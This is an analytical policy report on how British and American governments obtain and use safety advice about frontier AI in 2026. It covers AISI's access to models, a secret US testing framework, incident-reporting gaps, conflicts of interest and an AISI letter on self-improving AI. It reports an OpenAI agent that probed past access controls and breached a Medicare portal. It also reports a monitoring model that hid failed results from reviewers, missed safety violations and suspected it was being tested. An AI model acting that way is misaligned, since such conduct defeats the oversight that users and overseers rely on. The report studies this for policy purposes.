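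Commentators disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such episodes because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought no serious British strategy could rely on AISI for more than another two years. The episode may have mattered less because AISI had tested many earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra only days before, and a single refusal does not yet establish a policy.

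In July the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, citing American limits on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee was referring to the models themselves, but Britain's advice about them depends on the same few suppliers, which the government cannot quickly replace if they stop cooperating.

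### The framework that the White House did not publish

American officials had better access than British ones, but the public knew less about how they used it. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no way to stop a release. Later that month, the administration instead used export controls against Anthropic.

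The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, has the central role. Its director helps set the classified standard for how good at hacking a model must be to fall under the order, and then decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the policy writer Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside has the chance to catch a mistake. Liu also points out that the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

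The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these evaluations. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

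The closest thing to an official reason for the secrecy is in the order itself, which makes the assessment of hacking abilities classified. There are good reasons to classify it. A company that knew the exact test could train a model to stay just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses most worry the NSA. AISI keeps some of its methods secret for the first reason. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but they do not explain why the public cannot know when the system starts, how a firm becomes a trusted partner, or what happens if a model does badly.

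Opponents raised three main objections:

- **Fairness:** the large AI companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out, as Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued. A small developer cannot prepare for rules it has never seen.
- **Accountability:** organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for publication and warned that secrecy would cost the government the public's trust.
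- **Possible abuse:** the campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The fear was that officials could use a secret process to hide corruption or manipulate AI models.

The government responded quickly to Protect Democracy with 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, found that they revealed very little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the first page. The public was no better able to check officials' claims than it had been in the missile defence dispute of 1969.

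Secrecy is a greater concern if the government itself lacks information it needs. In a letter to Trump on 30 July, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 14 other campaigners and researchers wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown how limited the government's view of frontier models was. They praised OpenAI for reporting the incident diligently. They also asked Trump for an investigation with independent auditors, and for clear rules on what companies must disclose about their tests, unreleased models and accidents.

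### What a government misses when access is voluntary

Suppose that companies release ten frontier models in a year and two of them have a dangerous flaw. The companies let a state institute test only the other eight. The institute can then truthfully tell the prime minister that it did not find the flaw in any model it tested. Better tests would not help, because the error comes from the choice of models. This can happen even if the companies do not intend to deceive anyone, since a model that is behind schedule or commercially sensitive is more likely both to miss its government test and to have had a hurried safety review.

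Nothing published suggests that Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 for such a reason, but ministers cannot rule it out, and neither can an adviser who has not seen the model. A careful briefing would therefore list the models and incidents that the advisers know they have not examined, alongside the results for those they have.

Ministers can also learn what goes on inside the companies from staff who speak publicly. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at over 10%. Asked about such warnings, Narayan told reporters that "you have to take that seriously" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). He also said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient",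 and that getting from agents that misbehave to a threat to human existence took some large logical steps. These warnings can show ministers how worried insiders are, but they are a poor substitute for access, because a minister cannot check a personal estimate like Hubinger's against any test.

By late 2026 a few places required developers to report some incidents:

| Place | Must developers show a model to the government before release? | Must they report serious incidents? |
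|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | No |
| United States (federal) | No; the June order asks them to volunteer | No general duty |
| California | No | Yes, to the state |
| European Union | Not routinely, but the Commission can demand information and evaluate a model | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reports, legal powers to see models and any power to halt a release. The committee valued AISI's work but stressed that AISI was not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access or disclosure.

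The existing reporting duties would not necessarily have helped Australia. A company that reports to California or the EU has not necessarily told the Australian government, and the EU's law might not cover escapes during tests. Australia's government planned its own AI safety law for 2027.

Compulsory access would make engineers more guarded with testers. A company facing a British legal demand might also delay its launch there, and Britain would find it hard to enforce the demand against an American developer if the US government forbade it to comply. These are good reasons to expect limited results from a law on testing. They are weaker objections to a duty to report break-ins, because the victim needs to know and the developer can send a warning without handing over a model.

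### The British measures of 12 October

Narayan announced a set of defences in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He warned that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack similar to Australia's, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the measures:

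| Measure | Stage in October |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in government systems | Two pilots had helped to fix over 1,000 potential flaws; the government would extend them |
| Respond to incidents involving AI agents | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how |
| Report serious AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration |
| Cover loss of control in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The government would "explore" it |
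| Check developers' claims about how they build and test their systems | Details to follow in the coming months |
| Test the latest models | AISI had started |

Only the pilots and AISI's tests were already producing results. The pilots' result, a count of flaws, was clear enough for a minister to understand, but it did not show how many of the flaws were dangerous or how many remained. The other measures were plans, and most needed a decision from Parliament or the organisations that would have to carry them out.

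The proposal on near misses could matter a great deal. Before it entered the Medicare portal, the OpenAI agent had tried and failed to get private data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A rule that covers only successful break-ins would ignore that attempt, even though it showed that the agent was looking for a way past access controls. If the system had raised an alarm then and somebody had been watching, OpenAI might have stopped the agent before it reached Medicare. But agents fail often, and an institute that received a report of every failed login would soon stop reading them.

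The Cabinet Office said AISI's new tests followed work with developers "and the US Government". It did not name the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The wording suggests that British access to American models was now partly arranged between the two governments. This could make access more secure than if it depended on a company's goodwill, or it could give the US government a say in what British ministers learn.

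Narayan told the companies that they should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no legal power to make them comply.

### Matt Clifford and Rishi Sunak

Two men who had shaped Britain's policy on frontier AI later took jobs at Anthropic, a company affected by that policy. One of them, Matt Clifford, helped organise the Bletchley summit and advised Keir Starmer on AI until June 2025. He also chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, and he intended to keep that role when he accepted the Anthropic job in 2026.

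Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described the post as a global lobbying role and called the combination "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. She did not accuse Clifford of misusing his position. She asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed, how it would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic, and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to resolve.

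Recusal means a person with a conflict takes no part in a decision and ideally does not see the papers. It works well when the conflict touches only a few decisions, known in advance. If a chair faces 40 funding decisions a year and 2 involve the chair's other employer, somebody else can easily handle those two. But if 30 of the 40 concern AI, and the employer competes or might compete in most of those fields, strict recusal would leave the chair with a quarter of the job, while a looser version would not remove the conflict. Recusal also does little to stop a chair from taking general knowledge, such as which research the government thinks promising, into meetings with the other employer.

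Rishi Sunak's case shows how written conditions can deal with some conflicts of interest. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on new jobs, considered his application to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) found no sign that the job was a reward. As prime minister, Sunak had met the company only in groups, including the meeting with three chief executives in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. But he had founded AISI and led the government when it was deciding how to treat the whole industry. The committee also thought people could reasonably see the appointment as giving Anthropic unfair influence.

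It set five conditions:

1. Sunak must not use privileged information from his time in office.
2. He must not lobby the government for Anthropic or use his contacts to its advantage.
3. He must not advise it on bids or contracts relating to the British government's work.
4. His advice must stay within strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflict with his time as prime minister.
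5. He must not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

Sunak said he would give the pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the British government.

These limits are sensible, but the strictest expired in July 2026, two years after Sunak left office, and only the rule on privileged information still applies. The others ended just as relations between Anthropic and the government became most delicate, about ten months after the committee wrote its advice and two months before the dispute over Mythos 5.1. There is no public evidence that Sunak took part in that dispute, and the House of Commons separately bans its members from paid lobbying.

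A ban on all such links would also do harm. Experts on frontier AI are scarce, and most gained their experience at a handful of companies. Jade Leung of AISI and Paul Christiano, who sat on the advisory board of AISI's predecessor, had both worked at OpenAI. A former employee often knows which of a company's claims to doubt. If government service ruled out every later job in the industry, many of the best candidates would refuse to serve.

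This defence is strongest for people who have left a company and sold their shares. It is weaker for someone who works for the company and a public body at the same time, because the public body needs the person's expertise but does not need them to keep the company job. Rules about individuals also do not cover the government's own mixed interests. A minister who hopes to buy a company's product has a reason to prefer good news about it. In February 2025 the government signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic on using its models in public services and on joint security research with AISI.

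### How legislatures oversee private advice

MPs cannot usually read what AISI tells the prime minister, so they ask how reporting and testing work. In her letter about the Hugging Face incident, Onwurah asked which reporting requirements existed, whether Narayan thought them adequate, and why he trusted the developers to test their models properly. Her committee had been worried about access since 2024, when it asked the government for a list of the models AISI had tested, along with the findings and any changes developers had made as a result, according to Computer Weekly. Such a list would show MPs which models were missing from it without exposing any secret method.

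Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee on business and trade, had the more basic problem of getting AISI to agree to a meeting. After almost two months, AISI proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. Byrne complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne 2026), asked for a reply within eight days and sent a copy to Narayan. AISI may have had good reasons for the delay, since it spent part of that time investigating its own incident. But a body without a statutory basis has few formal duties to explain itself, and a committee's main way to put pressure on it is to make the delay public.

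Byrne also questioned Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he had sent no letter to cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, and enclosed a newspaper article he had written. The exchange shows how hard it is for outsiders to oversee advice, since a committee has to guess that a document exists before it can ask for it.

The hearing on 13 October was more productive. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A company head who briefs a minister alone seldom faces an informed critic straight afterwards. The committee,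 which Byrne chairs under its new name, published its list of ten gaps five weeks later.

In a public hearing, AISI's witnesses cannot describe an unreleased model without revealing what the developer shared in confidence, and a developer that feels exposed may share less next time. A committee could hear some evidence in private, but the public would then have to trust the MPs as well as the ministers.

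At the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the Australian government tabled emails that show, almost to the minute, how a warning sent to a public inbox reached the prime minister's office. The emails contained embarrassing facts about both OpenAI and the government, and gave a fuller account than either had offered before.

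## November 2026: the AI Security Institute's letter to the British Prime Minister

In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Days later, on Saturday 28 November, Andy Burnham called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham the next day.

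On Monday afternoon Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. His office published a news release at 3.14 pm and, ten minutes later, the AISI letter, which had been private for about a day. At 7.49 pm it added his own two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). AISI may have expected Burnham to publish its letter, which would make it rather different from the confidential advice that ministers usually get.

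### The attack on the pensions department

Burnham told MPs that the attack was "enabled using AI tools" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). The Prime Minister's Office said more cautiously that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. Speed alone is weak evidence, because hackers were using automated tools long before they had AI models. Records of the attackers' commands, or of their accounts with an AI company, would be stronger evidence.

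Burnham also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If so, the November count was more than six times the monthly average for that period. Some of the rise may have occurred because victims and investigators have learned to look for AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre saw nothing new in such attacks. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A minister briefed on these attacks may want to buy AI defences, even though updates and backups would do more.

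The DWP pays state pensions and benefits to millions of people, who can't switch to another department when its systems fail. The attack is therefore a good example of infrastructure dependence. By Burnham's account, people used AI as a tool in the attack, so it doesn't show AI escaping human control. Because he discussed the attack and the AISI letter at the same hearing, it was easy to take the attack as proof of what the letter said.

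### The three claims in the letter

De Zoete and Burnikell made three main claims, with different degrees of confidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | How sure the directors were |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself without human involvement has come "a lot closer" | Companies' figures on how much of their research AI does | Stated as fact, without a date |
| AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them | Faster growth in the length of hacking tasks AI can complete, and the other two claims | "Highly uncertain" |
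| Present safety techniques have "significant limitations" | Tests of recent models, and a lack of evidence that the techniques will work on stronger ones | Stated as fact |

The directors were firm about the present but doubtful about the future, which is reasonable. Their claim about the future matters most for policy, but it is also the least certain, and they gave no probability for it.

### How much AI research AI already does

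*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of the figures behind the first claim. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. Nobody has audited either company's figure.

The OpenAI figure measures how much the company used its agents, not what they discovered. If OpenAI had halved the price it put on that usage, the ratio would have been one to one without any change in the research. Anthropic's figure is more informative, but people still led the other 74% of the work. If AI had finished its share instantly and people had done theirs at the usual pace, the work would have taken 74% as long, so research would have gone 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could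 be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites another OpenAI figure. The number of days' work that agents did for each researcher rose elevenfold in five months, doubling about every six weeks. Progress may have sped up much less, since people may still have to check the agents' work or wait for computers to finish experiments.

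METR, the non-profit tester, tried to measure progress itself in a report that Anthropic commissioned. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have improved in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, as Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes. This is easy to misread as a claim that AI was responsible for 80% of the progress:

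- The company made two years' worth of progress, one more than normal.
- AI's help accounted for 80% of the extra year, or 0.8 years.
- That is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 40% of the total, and without the help there would still have been 1.2 years' worth.

METR said the estimate had "substantial uncertainty". It also reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the most important step. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains if people believe its models are speeding up their own development.

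*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Companies that sell shares must disclose risks, and their lawyers usually prefer to disclose too much rather than too little. The warning shows that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but not that it had happened.

### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

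In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

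This is good evidence against a general acceleration, especially because Google has much the same commercial reason as Anthropic to claim one. It is not conclusive, because research often gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and AI may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

In an interview published on 29 November, the day AISI's directors wrote to Burnham, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His account and the directors' may both be true, because he used the term for AI that helps people build its successors, while they were writing about AI that builds them without people. The situation may also have changed since Google DeepMind took its measurements in October. Repeating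 them on its newest models would show which explanation is right.

Hassabis, who chairs the company, spoke to Burnham the day before the interview appeared. It is not publicly known whether he described steady progress, an acceleration or both.

Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of AISI's first claim. AI does much more of the work of building AI than it did at the start of 2026, and it has probably sped up progress at one company, but no company has shown that it can leave the work to AI.

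### Whether oversight can keep up

The directors wrote that AI systems could take over more of the development of new models and speed it up, while "the ability to monitor those systems weakens". This is partly because a large team of AI agents makes thousands of changes to a program in a day, more than anyone can read. Companies therefore use AI models to check other AI models, and how well the monitoring works depends on how good the checking models are.

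AISI has good evidence on one side of this race. In February, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling in under five months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. AISI could not say this in May, because its tasks had become too easy to show whether a faster trend had begun. But hacking is only one skill, and models can also improve because companies spend more on computing power.

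Nobody has a comparable measure of oversight. To show that capabilities are outrunning oversight, an adviser would have to track both over time. Oversight could be tracked, for example, by giving each new generation of checkers the same set of hidden violations and counting how many they miss. AISI has measured only the trend in capabilities, so the second claim is an informed judgement.

Oversight can also fail because companies do not use the safeguards they have. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have co-written research with OpenAI and Anthropic staff, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Governments can deal with this problem more easily, because they can require a company to switch on an existing safeguard but cannot order it to invent one.

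The directors ended by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a serious reason to prepare early, as with an epidemic, where case numbers look small until shortly before hospitals fill up. But it also makes the warning hard to disprove, because after a quiet year an adviser could say that the acceleration is still to come.

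A prime minister could avoid this problem by asking in advance which signs would change the advisers' minds. Two suitable signs are the share of research that AI leads at Anthropic and the share of code changes that need a person at Google DeepMind, provided that the companies keep their definitions fixed and let somebody check the numbers. If both stayed level for a year, AISI ought to become less worried. If the share of code changes that need a person fell from 88% to 40%, ministers would have a warning well before it reached zero.

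### How limited present safety techniques are

Faisal reports that de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model always behaves as its developers intend. That is true, but the standard is very demanding. Engineers cannot ensure that a bridge will never fail either, so they estimate how often and how badly bridges fail, and then decide what margin of safety to add.

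AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra give some idea of how often a model fails when used to check transcripts for safety violations. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. The figure rose to 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified.

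A second checker would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each missed 19% of violations independently, both would miss about 3.6% of them (0.19²). Two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same violations, so the share missed by both could be close to 19%. The ten banks that all ran the same software had the same problem.

In 85% of runs, the model also suspected that it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching, so good results from such tests deserve less trust. In December 2025, AISI had found no sign that models deliberately did badly in its tests to hide their abilities. The new finding, that the model concealed failed results from a reviewer, concerns a different kind of deception, but it is much less reassuring.

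In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. His statement and the letter's can both be correct, because he was discussing existing agents, while De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A lack of evidence that a technique will work is a good reason not to rely on it, even though it doesn't show that the technique will fail. The third claim is the best supported of the three.

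### What Burnham announced

The announcements of 30 November dealt with both loss of control and infrastructure. Most of the firm commitments concerned infrastructure.

| Announcement | Main concern | Stage on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | Both, and the economic benefits of AI | Announced |
| "Manchester Compact" between G20 countries | Loss of control and misuse | Proposal for Britain's presidency in 2027 |
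| International standards drafted by AISI | Loss of control | Due before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December |
| AISI's expertise for other countries and for AI companies | Loss of control | Offer |
| Investigation into the DWP attack, and a review of its lessons | Infrastructure | Ordered |
| Rapid review of every department's cyber defences | Infrastructure | Burnham had asked the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to commission it |
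| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Infrastructure | Not yet law |
| £500 million in the Budget | Both | Funding on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Infrastructure | Due on 9 December |

The £500 million is for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to each. The split matters because testing models improves the advice that ministers get, while hospital backups are useful even if that advice is wrong.

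The bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for those that neglect security. Its rules did not cover government services such as the DWP's, but the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether they should be covered. The DWP, which had just lost services, would therefore have no legal duty under the bill until, at least, the review was complete and the rules were extended.

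The 24-hour limit would also do little to prevent delays like those of the summer. An organisation can only report an attack it knows about, and Services Australia did not know about the Medicare breach for 84 days. The government had said in October that it would explore covering loss of control in the bill, but the Prime Minister's Office did not mention this on 30 November.

None of the measures directly targeted the danger of many organisations relying on one supplier, although the bill extends to data centres and the firms that run other organisations' computers. The rapid review could help if the reviewers ask which suppliers and AI models the departments share, but they will miss the risk if they ask each department only about its own defences.

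### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 countries to agree on four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
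- **Benefit:** AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first principle describes a result that, according to AISI, nobody knows how to guarantee. Governments can sign it easily because it does not require any specific action. The second and third are more practical because an inspector can check whether a company reported an incident or let an expert in. Their value will depend on details such as how many days a developer has to report and whether it can choose its own inspector. AISI's draft standards may supply some of these details.

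Eleven days before the AISI letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its ten gaps in British law. The Compact touches on several of them, including incident reports, independent checks of safety claims and the containment of models during training. The published principles contain nothing on four others:

- a power to stop a dangerous release
- liability for harm
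- protection for whistleblowers
- stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model that anyone can download, which nobody can later recall

Burnham could fill some of these gaps at home without waiting for the G20. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. One argument for that order is that most frontier developers are American, and a strict British law might only lead them to delay their releases in Britain. But Britain will be asking other countries to make developers report incidents quickly, which its own law does not require.

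Britain will not host the G20 leaders' summit until November 2027, almost a year after the directors wrote in the AISI letter that progress "could now move extremely quickly". If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling in under five months, it would grow more than fivefold in a year. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times.

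### Reactions

Much of the comment was about what Burnham could do rather than whether AISI was right. In the Institute for Government's podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, Alex Hern of *The Economist* discussed how a prime minister, or anyone else, could prepare for the next AI shock. The think tank also published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. Focusing on preparation makes sense, because a government can prepare for failures without first deciding how likely self-improving AI is.

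Alex Karsodomski of Chatham House, which studies foreign policy, judged that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control, but only if the United States and China took part (Krasodomski, 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*). The Compact's greatest weakness is that it needs both countries. The strongest models are American and the best open models are Chinese, so an agreement without either country would leave out many of the developers it was meant for. The American government had already voted against the UN's scientific panel, even though the panel cannot recommend rules.

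Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, but did not ask them to slow down. Some campaigners wanted much more. In September several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded that governments must press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*). On 18 November his organisation published a statement in which leading figures condemned Anthropic's "reckless race" towards recursive self-improvement (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic*). Amodei has himself outlined a plan for a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, according to The Straits Times.

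Concern in Parliament extended beyond the governing party. The committee that listed the ten gaps has two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members among its eleven. It had already concluded that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". AISI, which had better access to the models than the MPs did, made a similar second claim but qualified it with the words "highly uncertain" and "could".

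The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten reported that the letter had caused surprise around the world. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, attributed this partly to who sent it. The newspaper also noted that Burnham's government had been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe, which may make other governments less willing to accept its call for guardrails.

### What publishing a private briefing gains and costs

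Because the letter was published, people could compare what the advisers wrote with how the prime minister presented it. Burnham read the directors' main sentence to MPs, including its caveats. In his office's news release, however, he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and the release left out the words "highly uncertain".

Other governments, most of which have no institute that can test a frontier model, can now read a British assessment without negotiating for it. Researchers can challenge the evidence, for example by pointing out that the companies' figures measure effort rather than results. The directors have also put their judgement on record, so people can check in a year or two whether it was right.

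The drawbacks of publication are harder to see. Advisers who expect it may leave out a worrying result because a developer shared it in confidence, or choose more striking words because journalists will read them. Developers may share less if they think a test result could appear in a letter to the prime minister. AISI has no legal power to make them cooperate, so this would harm its work more than a regulator's.

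A more serious problem is that the prime minister chose which letter to publish. If AISI wrote to him six times a year and he released only the letter that supported his plans for the G20, the public would get a misleading picture of its advice even if that letter was accurate. AISI now answers to his office, which makes suspicion of selective publication harder to dispel. Burnham also published what the state's testers told him that weekend, but not what Amodei and Hassabis told him, although their companies have the most recent evidence and a financial interest in how he interprets it.

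The gains from publication were probably greater in this case, because the known contents are mostly general judgements and figures that companies had released themselves, and nothing in them would help an attacker. A fixed rule would be better than leaving the choice to the prime minister. The government could publish every formal AISI assessment after, say, three months, remove only what would help attackers or reveal a company's secrets, and state how many passages it had removed. Advice on what ministers should do could stay private for longer. SAGE already publishes its minutes on a similar principle once an emergency ends, although a risk that grows over several years may never have a clear end.

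## December 2026: company disclosures about encryption and the American response

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly announced that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the encryption methods.

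The NSA also published a more alarming call for faster action that day. It wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) described "a strange tension" in the official information.

Both statements can be true, because the first rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. They would fit a weakness that a rich state could use today against a few targets, or one that nobody could use for ten years. The agencies gave no probability or confidence rating, so a hospital manager could not tell which case applied.

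### How the encryption works

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank have to agree on a secret key over a connection that someone might be tapping. Public-key encryption makes this possible. The bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it.

The method depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, one of the two most common kinds, the calculation is multiplication. Anyone can work out that 61 × 53 = 3,233, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes some searching. A 3,072-bit RSA key contains a number about 925 digits long, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind, uses a different one-way calculation and needs much shorter keys, often 256 bits. Both kinds also produce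 digital signatures, which prove, for example, that a software update came from its maker.

A large quantum computer could reverse both calculations quickly. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that no such computer exists and that one could be years away. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems meant to be hard even for that machine. The main American standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

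Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. They are easy to navigate with the secret key and very hard without it, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) explains. The same problem can be written as a long list of simultaneous equations with a small random error in each answer. A computer can solve exact equations quickly, but with hundreds of unknowns the errors accumulate and the usual method fails.

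Banks, hospitals and ministries nearly all use the same few encryption methods, so a flaw in the mathematics would affect all of them at once, whoever their suppliers are. Engineers can use an update to fix a software flaw like those Mythos found in the spring, but for a mathematical flaw they would have to replace the method everywhere it is used.

### Anthropic's finding on lattices

Two days before the agencies' announcement, Anthropic published a method its unreleased Claude models had found for attacking some lattice problems. It had shared the results on 16 November with several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG published its verdict on the same day as Anthropic's papers.

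CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack as a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than experts had expected. For a fixed number of building blocks in the lattice, the running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each block. An attack whose running time grows slowly can still be useless, because it may need an enormous amount of computation even for small lattices. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

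| Size *n* | Older attack: 2ⁿ steps | New attack: 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n^(log₂ n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁶⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹¹⁰⁰ |
| 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹¹²¹ |

The new attack outperforms earlier ones only in the last row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA stay in the first row because they keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. For the smallest versions of the two standards, CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel called the scale "galactic". The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible.

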